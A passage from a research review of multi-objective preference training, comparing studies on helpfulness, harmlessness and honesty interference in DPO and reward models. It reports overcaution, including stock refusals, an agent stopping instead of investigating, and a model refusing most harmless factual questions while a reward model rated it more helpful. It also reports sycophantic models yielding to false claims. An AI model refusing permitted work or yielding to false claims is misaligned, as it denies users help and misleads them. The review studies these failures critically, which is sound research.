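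To look for a cause, they identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each objective's data. About half of the selected neurons were in both groups, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons unique to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, the two sets of activations usually changed performance in opposite directions, with an average agreement of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On helpfulness tasks, agreement was close to zero (−0.04).

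These results suggest that the two objectives compete for some of the same neurons, at least on harmlessness tasks. The switching-off experiment is weaker evidence, because neurons that are highly active on both datasets may be ones the model needs to read any text. Another limitation is that the models in both families are small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found that small models were the most sensitive to mixing.

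### From reward models to DPO

DPO trains with the same kind of loss as a reward model, so if a reward model learns opposite rules from helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs, a DPO model probably will too. The results also suggest that a larger DPO model should perform better on a mixture of the two, and that a small share of harmlessness data may be enough to prevent the worst reversals.

A reward model, however, only has to pick the better of two finished answers, whereas a DPO model has to write its own. DPO can widen the gap in likelihood between a refusal and a harmful answer while making some third kind of answer more likely. Unlike a reward model, a DPO model also starts with preferences from earlier training, which may persist even when DPO shifts most of them in the wrong direction.

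A reward model's success with mixed data also doesn't guarantee that DPO will succeed. In Shirali and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary reward model recovered the average ranking from the same mixed labels far more often than DPO did. Tanwar and Atanasova leave DPO to future work, so evidence that objectives interfere in DPO has to come from experiments with DPO itself.

### A trade-off in agents

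Most such experiments use chat models, for which being safe often means refusing. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) instead trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. An evaluator model gave this run 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety.

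To build preference pairs, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and two evaluator models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score each attempt for safety and helpfulness. For the safety dataset, he paired attempts at the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2, and he did the same for helpfulness. For the combined dataset, he paired attempts whose average of the safety and helpfulness scores differed by at least 2, rather than pooling the pairs from the other two datasets.

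He then used DPO with LoRA to train each of four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on the two in sequence (in both orders), and on the combined pairs. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits. The evaluator that labelled a model's training pairs never scored that model, which reduces the risk that a model scores well by matching one evaluator's quirks. The table shows results at β = 0.05, averaged over the four models and both evaluators.

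| Training | Helpfulness (0–3) | Safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Combined pairs | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Safety training made the agents much safer and much less helpful, and later helpfulness training reversed little of either change. Plaut measures persistence as the share of the difference in safety between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models that remains after both stages. When helpfulness training came second, an average of 84% remained. When safety training came second, the equivalent figure for helpfulness was only 11% (4% at β = 0.1). The order of training therefore mattered much less than whether it included safety.

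One reason the helpfulness training failed to undo the safety training may be that it was weak. On its own, it left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 for the starting models. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but has not ruled it out. The helpfulness pairs did raise the safety-trained models' helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62.

Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. Plaut reports a linear correlation with an R² of 0.77. In the table, every kind of training that included safety lowered helpfulness by 0.67 to 0.82 points for each point of safety gained. Training on the combined pairs produced no clear Pareto improvement over the starting models, only a different trade-off near the same trend line.

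Better strategies were available, such as looking up the missing information before acting, or explaining the options and letting the user choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the models whose attempts went into the dataset, averaged 2.54 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety, well above the combined models on both measures.

The way Plaut built the combined pairs may explain why his models did not learn these strategies. A difference of 2 in the average requires a total difference of 4 across the two scores. Neither score can differ by more than 3, so the chosen attempt was always better on both safety and helpfulness. Although no pairs conflicted, the combined training lowered helpfulness from 2.22 to 1.67.

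The same rule excluded the most informative comparisons. According to Plaut's list of typical scores, a total refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Its average of 1.5 is less than 2 points from both the highest and lowest possible averages, so it could not appear in any combined pair. An agent that completes the task recklessly averages between 1.5 and 2, which is too high to be the rejected attempt. As a result, no combined pair had a careful success preferred to a refusal or to a reckless success. DPO does not control the probability of answers that its pairs leave out, and these models became more cautious.

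Pooling the safety and helpfulness pairs would have supplied both comparisons, but Plaut did not test this. The combined datasets were also much smaller, with 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with 10,151 to 13,380 for the single objectives. Plaut trained on them three times to compensate, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for more data. The experiment gives good evidence that safety training made these agents less helpful, but much weaker evidence about joint training.

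### Evidence for a smaller trade-off

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by training the objectives separately and merging the results. They used PKU-SafeRLHF to train four DPO models from the same starting model: one on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on each set with the labels reversed. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful model gives a helpfulness vector, and the harmlessness vector comes from the other two models in the same way. The researchers then added both vectors to the starting model:

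merged model = starting model + a × (helpfulness vector) + b × (harmlessness vector)

With a and b both set to 1, merging improved both qualities. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the helpfulness score rose from 0.25 to 1.39 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. These scores come from reward models and have no fixed range. Changing a or b after training shifted the balance between the two qualities smoothly. However, Liang and colleagues found mild trade-offs when they tested a finer grid of values.

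They explain this by the angle between the two vectors, whose cosine was 0.38 and 0.40 for two Llama models and 0.34 for Mistral-7B. Training for helpfulness therefore moved the weights partly in the same direction as training for harmlessness. Subtracting the reversed-label models makes this more convincing, because it removes changes that DPO would make whichever answer the labels favoured. Bhandari and colleagues found cosines close to zero, but this is compatible with the result because they compared gradients from single batches, which are much noisier than the total change over a training run.

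But the overlap may be specific to PKU-SafeRLHF, because a pair whose two labels favour the same answer trains both models in the same direction. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs, helpfulness training on this dataset also improved harmlessness, while helpfulness training on HH-RLHF reduced it. Liang and colleagues did not measure the cosine on HH-RLHF, where it could well be negative.

Merging also did much better than the joint baseline, a DPO model trained on labels that put safety first. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the merged model scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, compared with 0.72 and −0.45 for the joint model. Some of this gap is probably due to how far each model moved from the starting model. Each vector is the difference between two models trained on opposite labels. If all four DPO runs moved the weights equally far, the reported cosines imply that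 the merged model ended up about three times as far from the starting model as any one of them. Merging only the helpful and harmless models, without the reversed-label ones, gave 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness. This still beat the joint model, but by much less on harmlessness than the full merge did.

*MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates single-objective DPO models alongside several systems trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, all based on Alpaca-7B. It reports the percentage of answers that scored higher than Alpaca-7B's own, so 50% means no improvement. The table averages results over three prompt sets and two judges, GPT-4o and a reward model.

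| Model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on safety only | 76.7% | 41.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| Multi-Objective DPO | 62.5% | 51.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| MidPO | 86.1% | 63.1% |

DPO on safety alone made the model less helpful than Alpaca-7B, while DPO on helpfulness alone left safety almost unchanged. Multi-Objective DPO, which includes a harmlessness reward in the helpfulness loss, came within 1.4 points of the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness but was 14 points less safe than the safety-only model. Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm, was slightly safer than the safety-only DPO model and 2 points less helpful than the helpfulness-only one. The two joint methods were similarly helpful but differed widely in safety, so the size of the trade-off depends on the method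 as well as on the objectives.

MidPO beat both single-objective models on their own objectives, but the comparison favours MidPO. Qi and colleagues first train two LoRA adapters, a safety expert and a helpfulness expert, with a modified DPO loss. This loss requires a larger margin between two answers when a reward model for the same objective scores them further apart. They then train a small router network to weight the two experts. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky prompts, the helpfulness expert alone won 76.0% of comparisons on helpfulness, according to the reward model, while ordinary DPO won 51.4%. So most of MidPO's helpfulness advantage over DPO on this test comes from better single-objective training.

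On the same test, MidPO was somewhat less helpful than its own experts (70.3% against 76.0%) and somewhat safer (88.7% against 85.1%). Its average scores were almost identical to theirs, at 3.98 against 4.01 for safety and −0.38 for both on helpfulness. The system could therefore keep nearly everything the separate experts had learned. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the router gave more weight to the helpfulness expert on safe questions and to the safety expert on unsafe ones, much as Bai and colleagues supposed a large reward model does.

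None of these systems is a plain pooled DPO model. The closest is a variant that Qi and colleagues trained with a single DPO run on safety-first labels. Judging by the gains they report for MidPO over it, this variant won about 85% of Do-Not-Answer comparisons on safety and 67% on helpfulness, well above the two single-objective DPO models (74.8% and 51.4%). Lou and colleagues found the opposite with similar labels, so small decisions about labelling or training appear to affect the results a great deal.

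### Refusals, prompts and judges

A stock refusal suits almost any prompt, so a model can satisfy harmlessness pairs without learning what makes a request dangerous. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models seem to have done this. Liang and colleagues give an example from their merged model, using a prompt that asked how to design the escape from a convenience-store robbery in a game. The starting model suggested sneaky or creative ways out, but the merged model objected to any game that involved cruelty, even simulated cruelty.

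The agents learned a similar shortcut. After safety training, one responded to the metformin request by asking the user to confirm the new dose. The question was sensible, but the agent ended the task at the same time, so its attempt to look up the patient's details never ran. The evaluator gave the agent 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and Plaut considers the helpfulness score slightly generous. Asking and stopping is easier to learn than investigating before acting, and it is just as safe.

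Whether such a shortcut appears to reduce helpfulness depends on the prompts. If a user asks for help trafficking wild animals, a refusal is safe and a detailed answer is not, so the objectives conflict, at least if the helpfulness labels reward compliance. A good answer to an ordinary question satisfies both objectives. Qi and colleagues mostly test prompts of the first kind. They use Do-Not-Answer, which consists of risky prompts, and only the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix. A loss of helpfulness on these prompts may mean only that the model refused as it should.

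In most of Plaut's tasks, an agent can be both safe and helpful, so incompatible objectives don't explain the trade-off he found. That makes it more troubling in some ways, because his models had room to improve on both measures but learned to give up one for the other.

The measured effect of safety training on helpfulness also depends on the judge. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the safety-only DPO model's average helpfulness win rate against Alpaca-7B was 48% with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly below parity, and 35% with the reward model. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the same Safe RLHF answers were rated more helpful than Alpaca-7B's under GPT-4o (59.6%) but less helpful under the reward model (43.5%).

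Plaut's averages hide a similar split. For the combined training at β = 0.05, helpfulness fell by 0.90 points according to Qwen 3 32B and by 0.19 according to GPT-5 mini. Each judge scored models trained on the other's labels, so the difference may not be due to the judges alone. When Phi 4 was trained on helpfulness and then safety at β = 0.1, GPT-5 mini scored it higher on both measures, with helpfulness rising from 2.20 to 2.30 and safety from 1.30 to 2.02. According to Qwen 3 32B, the same kind of training greatly reduced helpfulness.

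People may rate answers that lecture the user lower than model judges do. Liang and colleagues describe a user who asked how to make a former partner regret a break-up. The answer called this unethical and illegal and warned of criminal charges. GPT-4o rated it favourably, but the human raters did not.

Some scoring methods barely detect over-refusal. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), a Pareto improvement on those two measures. But when GPT-4o rated its answers to 817 harmless factual questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), the average was 0.70, compared with 0.10 for the DPO version. The helpfulness reward model thus gave the higher score to a model that avoids most factual questions, which few users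 would call more helpful.

Researchers also assign over-refusal to different objectives. A needless refusal lowers the helpfulness score in Plaut's experiment, but in Tanwar and Atanasova's it lowers the harmlessness score, because they group all the XSTest requests under harmlessness. Liang and colleagues report over-refusal separately. The choice affects the results, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If Tanwar and Atanasova had counted the two tasks in which answering is correct as helpfulness tasks, the mixed model's deficit on harmlessness would have grown from 10 points to 31, and its deficit on helpfulness from 1 point to about 4.

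## Honesty and other objectives that overlap

Helpfulness and honesty should be easier to train together than helpfulness and harmlessness, since labellers judging either helpfulness or honesty should reject an answer with a made-up date. When two objectives favour the same answers, the preference pairs for one serve as extra training data for the other, and a joint model could beat both single-objective models. Bhandari and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback seem to be an example, because honesty pairs taught the model to follow instructions about as well as instruction-following pairs did. But two sets of labels can also agree because the same rater produced both.

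### One rater, several scores

GPT-4 assigned every score in UltraFeedback. A rater who likes an answer overall tends to mark it up on each separate quality, which psychologists call the halo effect. A fluent, well-organised answer might get a high honesty score even if it sounds surer than it should. A simple model of this is

helpfulness score = actual helpfulness + overall impression

honesty score = actual honesty + overall impression

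Suppose actual helpfulness and actual honesty are unrelated and have the same variance across answers. If the variance of the overall impression is v times as large, the correlation between the two scores is v / (1 + v), which is 0.5 when v is 1 and 0.71 when v is 2.5.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, a study of a language model with a separate output head for each objective, reports correlations for UltraFeedback of 0.715 between helpfulness and honesty, 0.744 between honesty and truthfulness, and 0.490 between helpfulness and truthfulness. A strong halo effect could produce the 0.715 correlation even if helpfulness and honesty were unrelated. The same correlation could also arise without a halo effect if helpful answers really do tend to be honest, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

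Developers would want to know whether the halo explanation is right, because if it is, DPO on honesty labels mostly trains a model to make a good impression. The model's helpfulness score then rises too, since raters also reward a good impression when they judge helpfulness. The experiment appears to show positive transfer, but the model may be hardly more honest than before. Some raters do judge different qualities separately. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings barely correlate with verbosity ratings, although the same people gave both.

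Correlated objectives also conflict more often than one might expect. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they rank two randomly chosen answers in opposite orders with probability arccos(r) / π. This probability is 50% for unrelated scores, 25% at a correlation of 0.715, and still 11% at 0.94. Helpfulness and honesty reportedly conflict in 24.2% of samples, which is close to the figure for a correlation of 0.715.

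Helpfulness and honesty agree in one of the study's examples and disagree in another. In the first, a user asked how to scan files for credit card numbers. The helpfulness head produced a usable script, but the script printed the numbers on the screen, and the answer included an instruction to install a module that already comes with Python. The honesty head's answer had neither mistake, so it was arguably more helpful as well. In the second, a user asked what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer included speculation about the player's future, while the honesty head's answer kept to the source passage.

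### One head or three

For the main experiment, the researchers made three sets of preference pairs from UltraFeedback: 59,200 for helpfulness, 57,300 for honesty and 50,800 for truthfulness. For each objective, they paired each prompt's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers and left out ties. UltraFeedback has only about 64,000 prompts, so most prompts must appear in all three sets.

The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback's preferred answers and then ran DPO. The pooled model has one ordinary output layer and trains on all three sets of pairs. The merged model combines three single-objective models. The separate heads share one network, but each trains only on its own objective's pairs. After training, the researchers can use one head or average the outputs of several. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

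| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 ± 0.007 | 0.304 ± 0.007 | 0.189 ± 0.003 |
| After fine-tuning, before DPO | 0.555 ± 0.004 | 0.300 ± 0.002 | 0.199 ± 0.009 |
| Pooled DPO, one head | 0.604 ± 0.008 | 0.306 ± 0.010 | 0.201 ± 0.010 |
| Merged single-objective models | 0.613 ± 0.001 | 0.322 ± 0.005 | 0.215 ± 0.004 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.631 ± 0.005 | 0.347 ± 0.007 | 0.224 ± 0.010 |
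| Honesty head | 0.626 ± 0.005 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 0.230 ± 0.005 |
| Truthfulness head | 0.626 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.003 | 0.229 ± 0.006 |
| All three heads, averaged | 0.639 ± 0.004 | 0.369 ± 0.004 | 0.248 ± 0.007 |

The pooled model became more helpful, but its gains in honesty and truthfulness over the fine-tuned model were smaller than the standard deviations, even though it trained on more than 100,000 honesty and truthfulness pairs. Merging the single-objective models gave slightly better scores on all three measures, by 0.009 to 0.016. These results don't measure interference directly, because the researchers scored the single-objective models only after merging them.

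The error bars may also be too narrow, because it's unclear whether the researchers repeated the training. The starting model had no training in this experiment, but its error bars are about as wide as those of the trained models, so some of the variation must come from sampling different answers.

They credit the separate heads with preventing conflicts, since each head's output layer follows only one objective's gradient. But the three heads perform almost identically. The helpfulness head is within 0.005 of the honesty head on both helpfulness and honesty, and the honesty head scores as well on truthfulness as the truthfulness head does. If one set of output weights can work nearly equally well for all three objectives, it's hard to see why the pooled model, which also has one set, does so much worse. Something else about the training may explain the gap. Training three heads on the same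 shuffled pool would help test this.

Averaging the heads improved every score, but the choice of heads hardly mattered. Averaging the honesty and truthfulness heads gave a helpfulness score of 0.633, about the same as the helpfulness head alone. The improvement looks more like the ordinary benefit of averaging slightly different models than a balance between objectives.

The pooled model depended heavily on agreement between the labels. The researchers built a set of 7,500 pairs in which one answer was more helpful and the other more honest. Pooled DPO on these pairs lowered helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073, both far below the starting model. The separate heads still scored above 0.60 on helpfulness and above 0.35 on honesty.

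### Transfer in the labels

The heads could have become similar because the labels agree or because the heads share a network. Another experiment in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* helps to distinguish these explanations because it does not change the language model's weights. The language model generates five continuations at a time, usually about a sentence long, and a reward model for one objective selects the best, from which the language model then continues.

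| Reward model that picks | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

Selecting for any one objective raised all three scores, and selecting for honesty raised the truthfulness score at least as much as selecting for truthfulness did. Only the reward models were trained here, so this transfer can't come from the objectives sharing a language model's weights. It comes from what the reward models learned from GPT-4's labels. The scores in both tables also come from reward models for these objectives, so a halo effect in the labels, where a response's rating on one objective influences its ratings on the others, would affect both training and evaluation.

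In the same study's mathematics experiment, by contrast, the two kinds of label came from different sources. The researchers labelled accuracy by checking final answers against the known solutions, while a Qwen model judged whether explanations were engaging. Selecting steps for accuracy raised accuracy from 69% to 76%. The share of engaging solutions went from 51% to 47%, a change within the error bars, and there was no sign of positive transfer. Accuracy and engagement are less alike than honesty and truthfulness, so the source of the labels may not be the whole explanation.

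Joint DPO on the same two objectives did make the heads behave alike. The accuracy head produced engaging solutions 87% of the time, compared with 88% for the engagement head and 59% for the fine-tuned model. The accuracy head's output weights were never trained on engagement pairs, so the effect must have come through the shared network. Accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% for both heads, about the same as after fine-tuning, so training for engagement does not seem to have reduced it.

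Human raters confirmed the engagement gain but found it smaller. On 100 problems, the Qwen judge rated 46% of the starting model's solutions as engaging, compared with 85% of the three-run method's averaged-head solutions. Three human annotators, by majority vote, rated 64% and 87% as engaging. The honesty scores have had no comparable human check, but Yang and colleagues also measured honesty with a separate test, HaluEval-Wild. On that test, one model was slightly less honest after helpfulness training.

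### Toxicity and emotional awareness

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports both positive transfer and interference in the same experiment. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Emotional awareness here means recognising the user's feelings and taking them into account.

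These labels could also reflect a halo effect, since one person gave all five ratings and might have let an overall impression of the answer influence each one. But the raters clearly distinguished some of the qualities. They judged 20.8% of the answers they called emotionally aware to be toxic as well, and 33.5% to be stereotypically biased. Ali and colleagues excluded participants who gave the same rating on every scale, which removes careless raters, because someone who strongly agrees that an answer is both toxic and helpful probably isn't reading it. It would not remove raters influenced by a halo effect, who would rate an answer they liked low on toxicity and high on helpfulness.

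The researchers used DPO with LoRA to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, whose safety training had been removed or reduced. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. The table shows the average change from the models before DPO.

| DPO labels | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
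| Emotional awareness only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Both | −0.159 | +0.084 |

Training on either objective also improved the other. Emotional-awareness labels alone produced 60% of the toxicity reduction that toxicity labels did, and toxicity labels produced most of the gain in emotional awareness. Despite this transfer, the joint model reduced toxicity less than the toxicity-only model did (p = 0.022).

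A compromise between the two sets of labels would explain this result. Emotional-awareness labels favour less toxic answers on average, but not in every case, so adding them weakens the training signal against toxicity. The joint model reduced toxicity by 0.159, somewhat less than the midpoint of the two single-objective results, 0.195. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.037, so this gap is only about one standard error. The yes-or-no score for emotional awareness may be too coarse to detect small differences between the three kinds of training.

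Whether interference caused the loss depends on how many toxicity pairs the joint model trained on. Ali and colleagues say they pooled all the pairs from both objectives, which would give the joint model every toxicity pair that the toxicity-only model had and rule out dilution. But they don't report the number of pairs or updates, and if they stopped both runs after the same number of updates, the joint model would have trained on fewer toxicity pairs.

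Another of their experiments suggests that fewer labels would have made little difference. Each answer had about three raters. When the researchers averaged those ratings into one, toxicity-only DPO reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as when they kept every rating. The reduction was only 0.158 when they took the majority vote and 0.146 when they used one rater chosen at random. So how the researchers combined the toxicity ratings could shrink the reduction as much as adding a second objective.

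The evidence for interference is tentative. The p-value of 0.022 comes from one of six comparisons between these three kinds of model, and a standard correction for six tests would raise it to about 0.13. The calculation also treats the toxicity-only and joint results as independent, even though both come from the same seven starting models. Comparing the two results for each starting model would probably give a more precise estimate.

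### Resisting false claims and accepting corrections

Honesty involves objectives that can conflict. An honest model should keep a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one (giving it up would be sycophancy), but change a wrong answer when the user corrects it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested for both failures and trained against them in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*.

Their test, DuET-PD, uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety. After the model answers, a simulated user spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. In every message, the user claims that "the correct answer is actually" some option, and in most, the user adds an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion. After each turn, the researchers ask the model the original question again.

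They used half of the questions to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the model's ideal replies, which refuted false claims and accepted valid corrections. The resist-only dataset rewards refuting false claims and then giving the right answer. The holistic dataset contains all of that and adds pairs that reward accepting valid corrections, so training on it is joint training on two objectives. Both datasets also reward correct first answers.

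The table shows how often each model changed its answer by the end of the third turn, averaged over seven styles of persuasion. A good model would have low numbers in the columns for false claims and high numbers in those for corrections.

| Model | Knowledge: gave in to false claims | Knowledge: accepted corrections | Safety: gave in to false claims | Safety: accepted corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
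| Starting model | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Starting model, told to be cautious | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only DPO | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist-only training stopped the model from accepting false claims, but it also made the model reject nearly all valid corrections. Training on this single objective therefore severely hurt a closely related one. With more resist-only data, the model became more resistant and accepted fewer corrections.

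Compared with the resist-only model, the holistic model shows clear interference on resistance. It gave in to false claims on 74% of knowledge questions instead of 7%, and on 14% of safety questions instead of 1%. Dilution is an unlikely explanation, because the holistic dataset includes all the resist-only pairs. Tan and colleagues did not train a model only to accept corrections, so the same comparison can't be made for that objective. The starting model already accepted almost every correction on knowledge questions, so there was little room for improvement there.

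But the resist-only model is a poor standard for honesty, since a model can score well just by ignoring the user. A more informative measure is the rate of accepting corrections minus the rate of giving in to false claims. On safety questions, this difference is −23 points for the starting model, 1 point for the resist-only model and 56 points for the holistic model. Joint training therefore taught the model to tell good arguments from bad ones, or at least right answers from wrong ones, while resist-only training did not. Similarly, among Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, only the mixed model could tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

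On knowledge questions, the holistic model's difference is only 16 points. The false claims and the valid corrections have the same form, so the model can separate them only if it has some information about the right answer. Before any persuasion, it answered 38% of the knowledge questions correctly, no better than before training, and 89% of the safety questions, up from 72%. The two objectives never require opposite replies to the same message, but without information about the right answer, a model can't determine which objective applies. Tan and colleagues' results for other models are roughly consistent with this. Of the nine they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the highest initial accuracy on knowledge questions and the largest differences, 34 and 25 points.

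The mix of training pairs may also have contributed. If the training questions followed the same rule as the test, with false claims only after a right answer and corrections only after a wrong one, about 63% of the knowledge questions would have produced pairs that reward accepting the user's claim, compared with about 28% of the safety questions. The holistic model leaned towards accepting claims about knowledge and resisting claims about safety, as one would expect from those proportions. Rebalancing the knowledge pairs might therefore recover some of the lost resistance, though the model would probably also accept fewer corrections.

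The rates for accepting safety corrections are based on small numbers of wrong answers. Of the 472 safety test questions, the starting model got 132 wrong at the first attempt, the resist-only model 47 and the holistic model 52. The errors that remain after DPO are probably on harder questions, so the holistic model's 70% and the starting model's 72% aren't strictly comparable. The gap between 70% and 1% is far too large for this to explain.

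## Pairs on which the objectives disagree

Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. Answer A gives quantities and steps, and answer B refuses. Annotators who judge helpfulness by accuracy and detail, as those for PKU-SafeRLHF did, prefer A, while annotators who judge harmlessness prefer B. If a team pools their labels, the pair enters the data twice with opposite labels, and the gradients from the two copies cancel at the start of training.

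Suppose the model then learns to refuse from other harmlessness pairs, and its margin for A over B falls to −2. The helpfulness copy now pushes the margin up with a gradient weight of 0.88, while the harmlessness copy pushes it down with a weight of 0.12. Training on a pool with many such pairs should therefore improve the model little on either objective.

### How often the labels conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted conflicting pairs in BeaverTails, which contains safety-related questions, and in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Tsoi and Dönmez counted the pairs on which helpfulness conflicted with one other objective at a time. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, give a figure for conflicting pairs in HelpSteer2.

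| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.8% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Three attributes | 11.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | All five attributes | 17.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness and correctness | 2.7% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness and verbosity | 22.6% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
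| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and instruction-following | 16.4% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and truthfulness | 19.2% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 40% | Xu and colleagues |

The BeaverTails figure is only slightly worse than the 50% expected if the objectives were unrelated. If the scores were normally distributed, it would correspond to a correlation of about −0.12. The two sets of labels are close to unrelated overall, but they could still be strongly opposed on some prompts and agree on others.

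The HelpSteer2 figure is harder to interpret. The dataset has no harmlessness labels, so the comparison presumably relies on a reward model's scores. Most of its prompts are ordinary requests, for which neither answer is dangerous and the difference in harmlessness may be mostly noise. Many of the conflicts in that 40% may therefore be very different from the pair about toxic gas.

### Raising the share of conflicts

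Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflicts by drawing equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness in BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca-7B with Multi-Objective DPO and with "DPO soups", which trains one DPO model per objective and merges their weights. For each subset, they produced models at several weightings of the two objectives and plotted the scores. The best trade-offs form a curve, the Pareto front, on which no model can gain on one objective without losing on the other.

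As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the fronts got steadily worse for both methods and both datasets. The decline was greater for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. When 90% of pairs conflicted, the merged models from DPO soups were hardly better than the model before preference training. On BeaverTails, the pattern was the same for a version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned on that dataset's answers.

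For DPO soups, averaging the weights explains much of this. If nearly every pair conflicts, the helpfulness and harmlessness models train on nearly opposite labels. Their weights tend to move in opposite directions, so averaging them brings the merged model back toward its starting point. Neither model was trained on contradictory labels, so the cancellation comes from the merge.

At the other extreme, with no conflicts, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are identical. The two DPO models are then trained on the same data and should be nearly the same, whatever the weighting. Li and colleagues found that the range of trade-offs shrank as they removed conflicts. They suggest this happened because the filtered data was less varied, but identical labels would be enough to cause it.

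This test did not include plain pooled DPO, so it does not directly measure how conflicting pairs affect a pooled run. The best direct measurement comes from the UltraFeedback experiment with separate output heads, in which pooled DPO on 7,500 conflicting pairs left the model far less helpful and honest than it was at the start. That is worse than expected if the conflicting preferences had only cancelled out, possibly because both answers in a pair became less likely and some poor third answer became more likely.

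### Writing a better answer

Many conflicts arise because neither answer is very good. For the question about toxic gas, a third answer, C, could explain which products people should never mix, why the fumes are dangerous and what to do after an accident. C would be safer than A and more useful than B. If it is also at least as useful as A and at least as safe as B, a team can replace the conflicting pair with two that don't conflict, C over A and C over B.

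Li and colleagues automate this in a method called SIPO. It starts with one DPO model for each objective and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each prompt, it generates several new answers by combining the models' predictions for each next token, using a different weighting of the objectives for each answer.
2. It asks the combined model to criticise each answer from the point of view of each objective, and to rewrite it.
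3. It scores the new and original answers with the DPO models, and with merged versions of them, and keeps a new answer only if it beats both originals on every score.
4. It continues DPO training with the new answer as the chosen one and each original in turn as the rejected one. An extra term in the loss keeps the new answers likely.

On BeaverTails, SIPO's reported average gains over the methods it was compared with are 2.1 on the helpfulness score and 3.0 on the harmlessness score. SIPO also combines the models' predictions when it answers test prompts. This technique beat all the other DPO methods without any further training, so the fairest comparison is between SIPO and this technique alone. SIPO still beat it, by more on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer.

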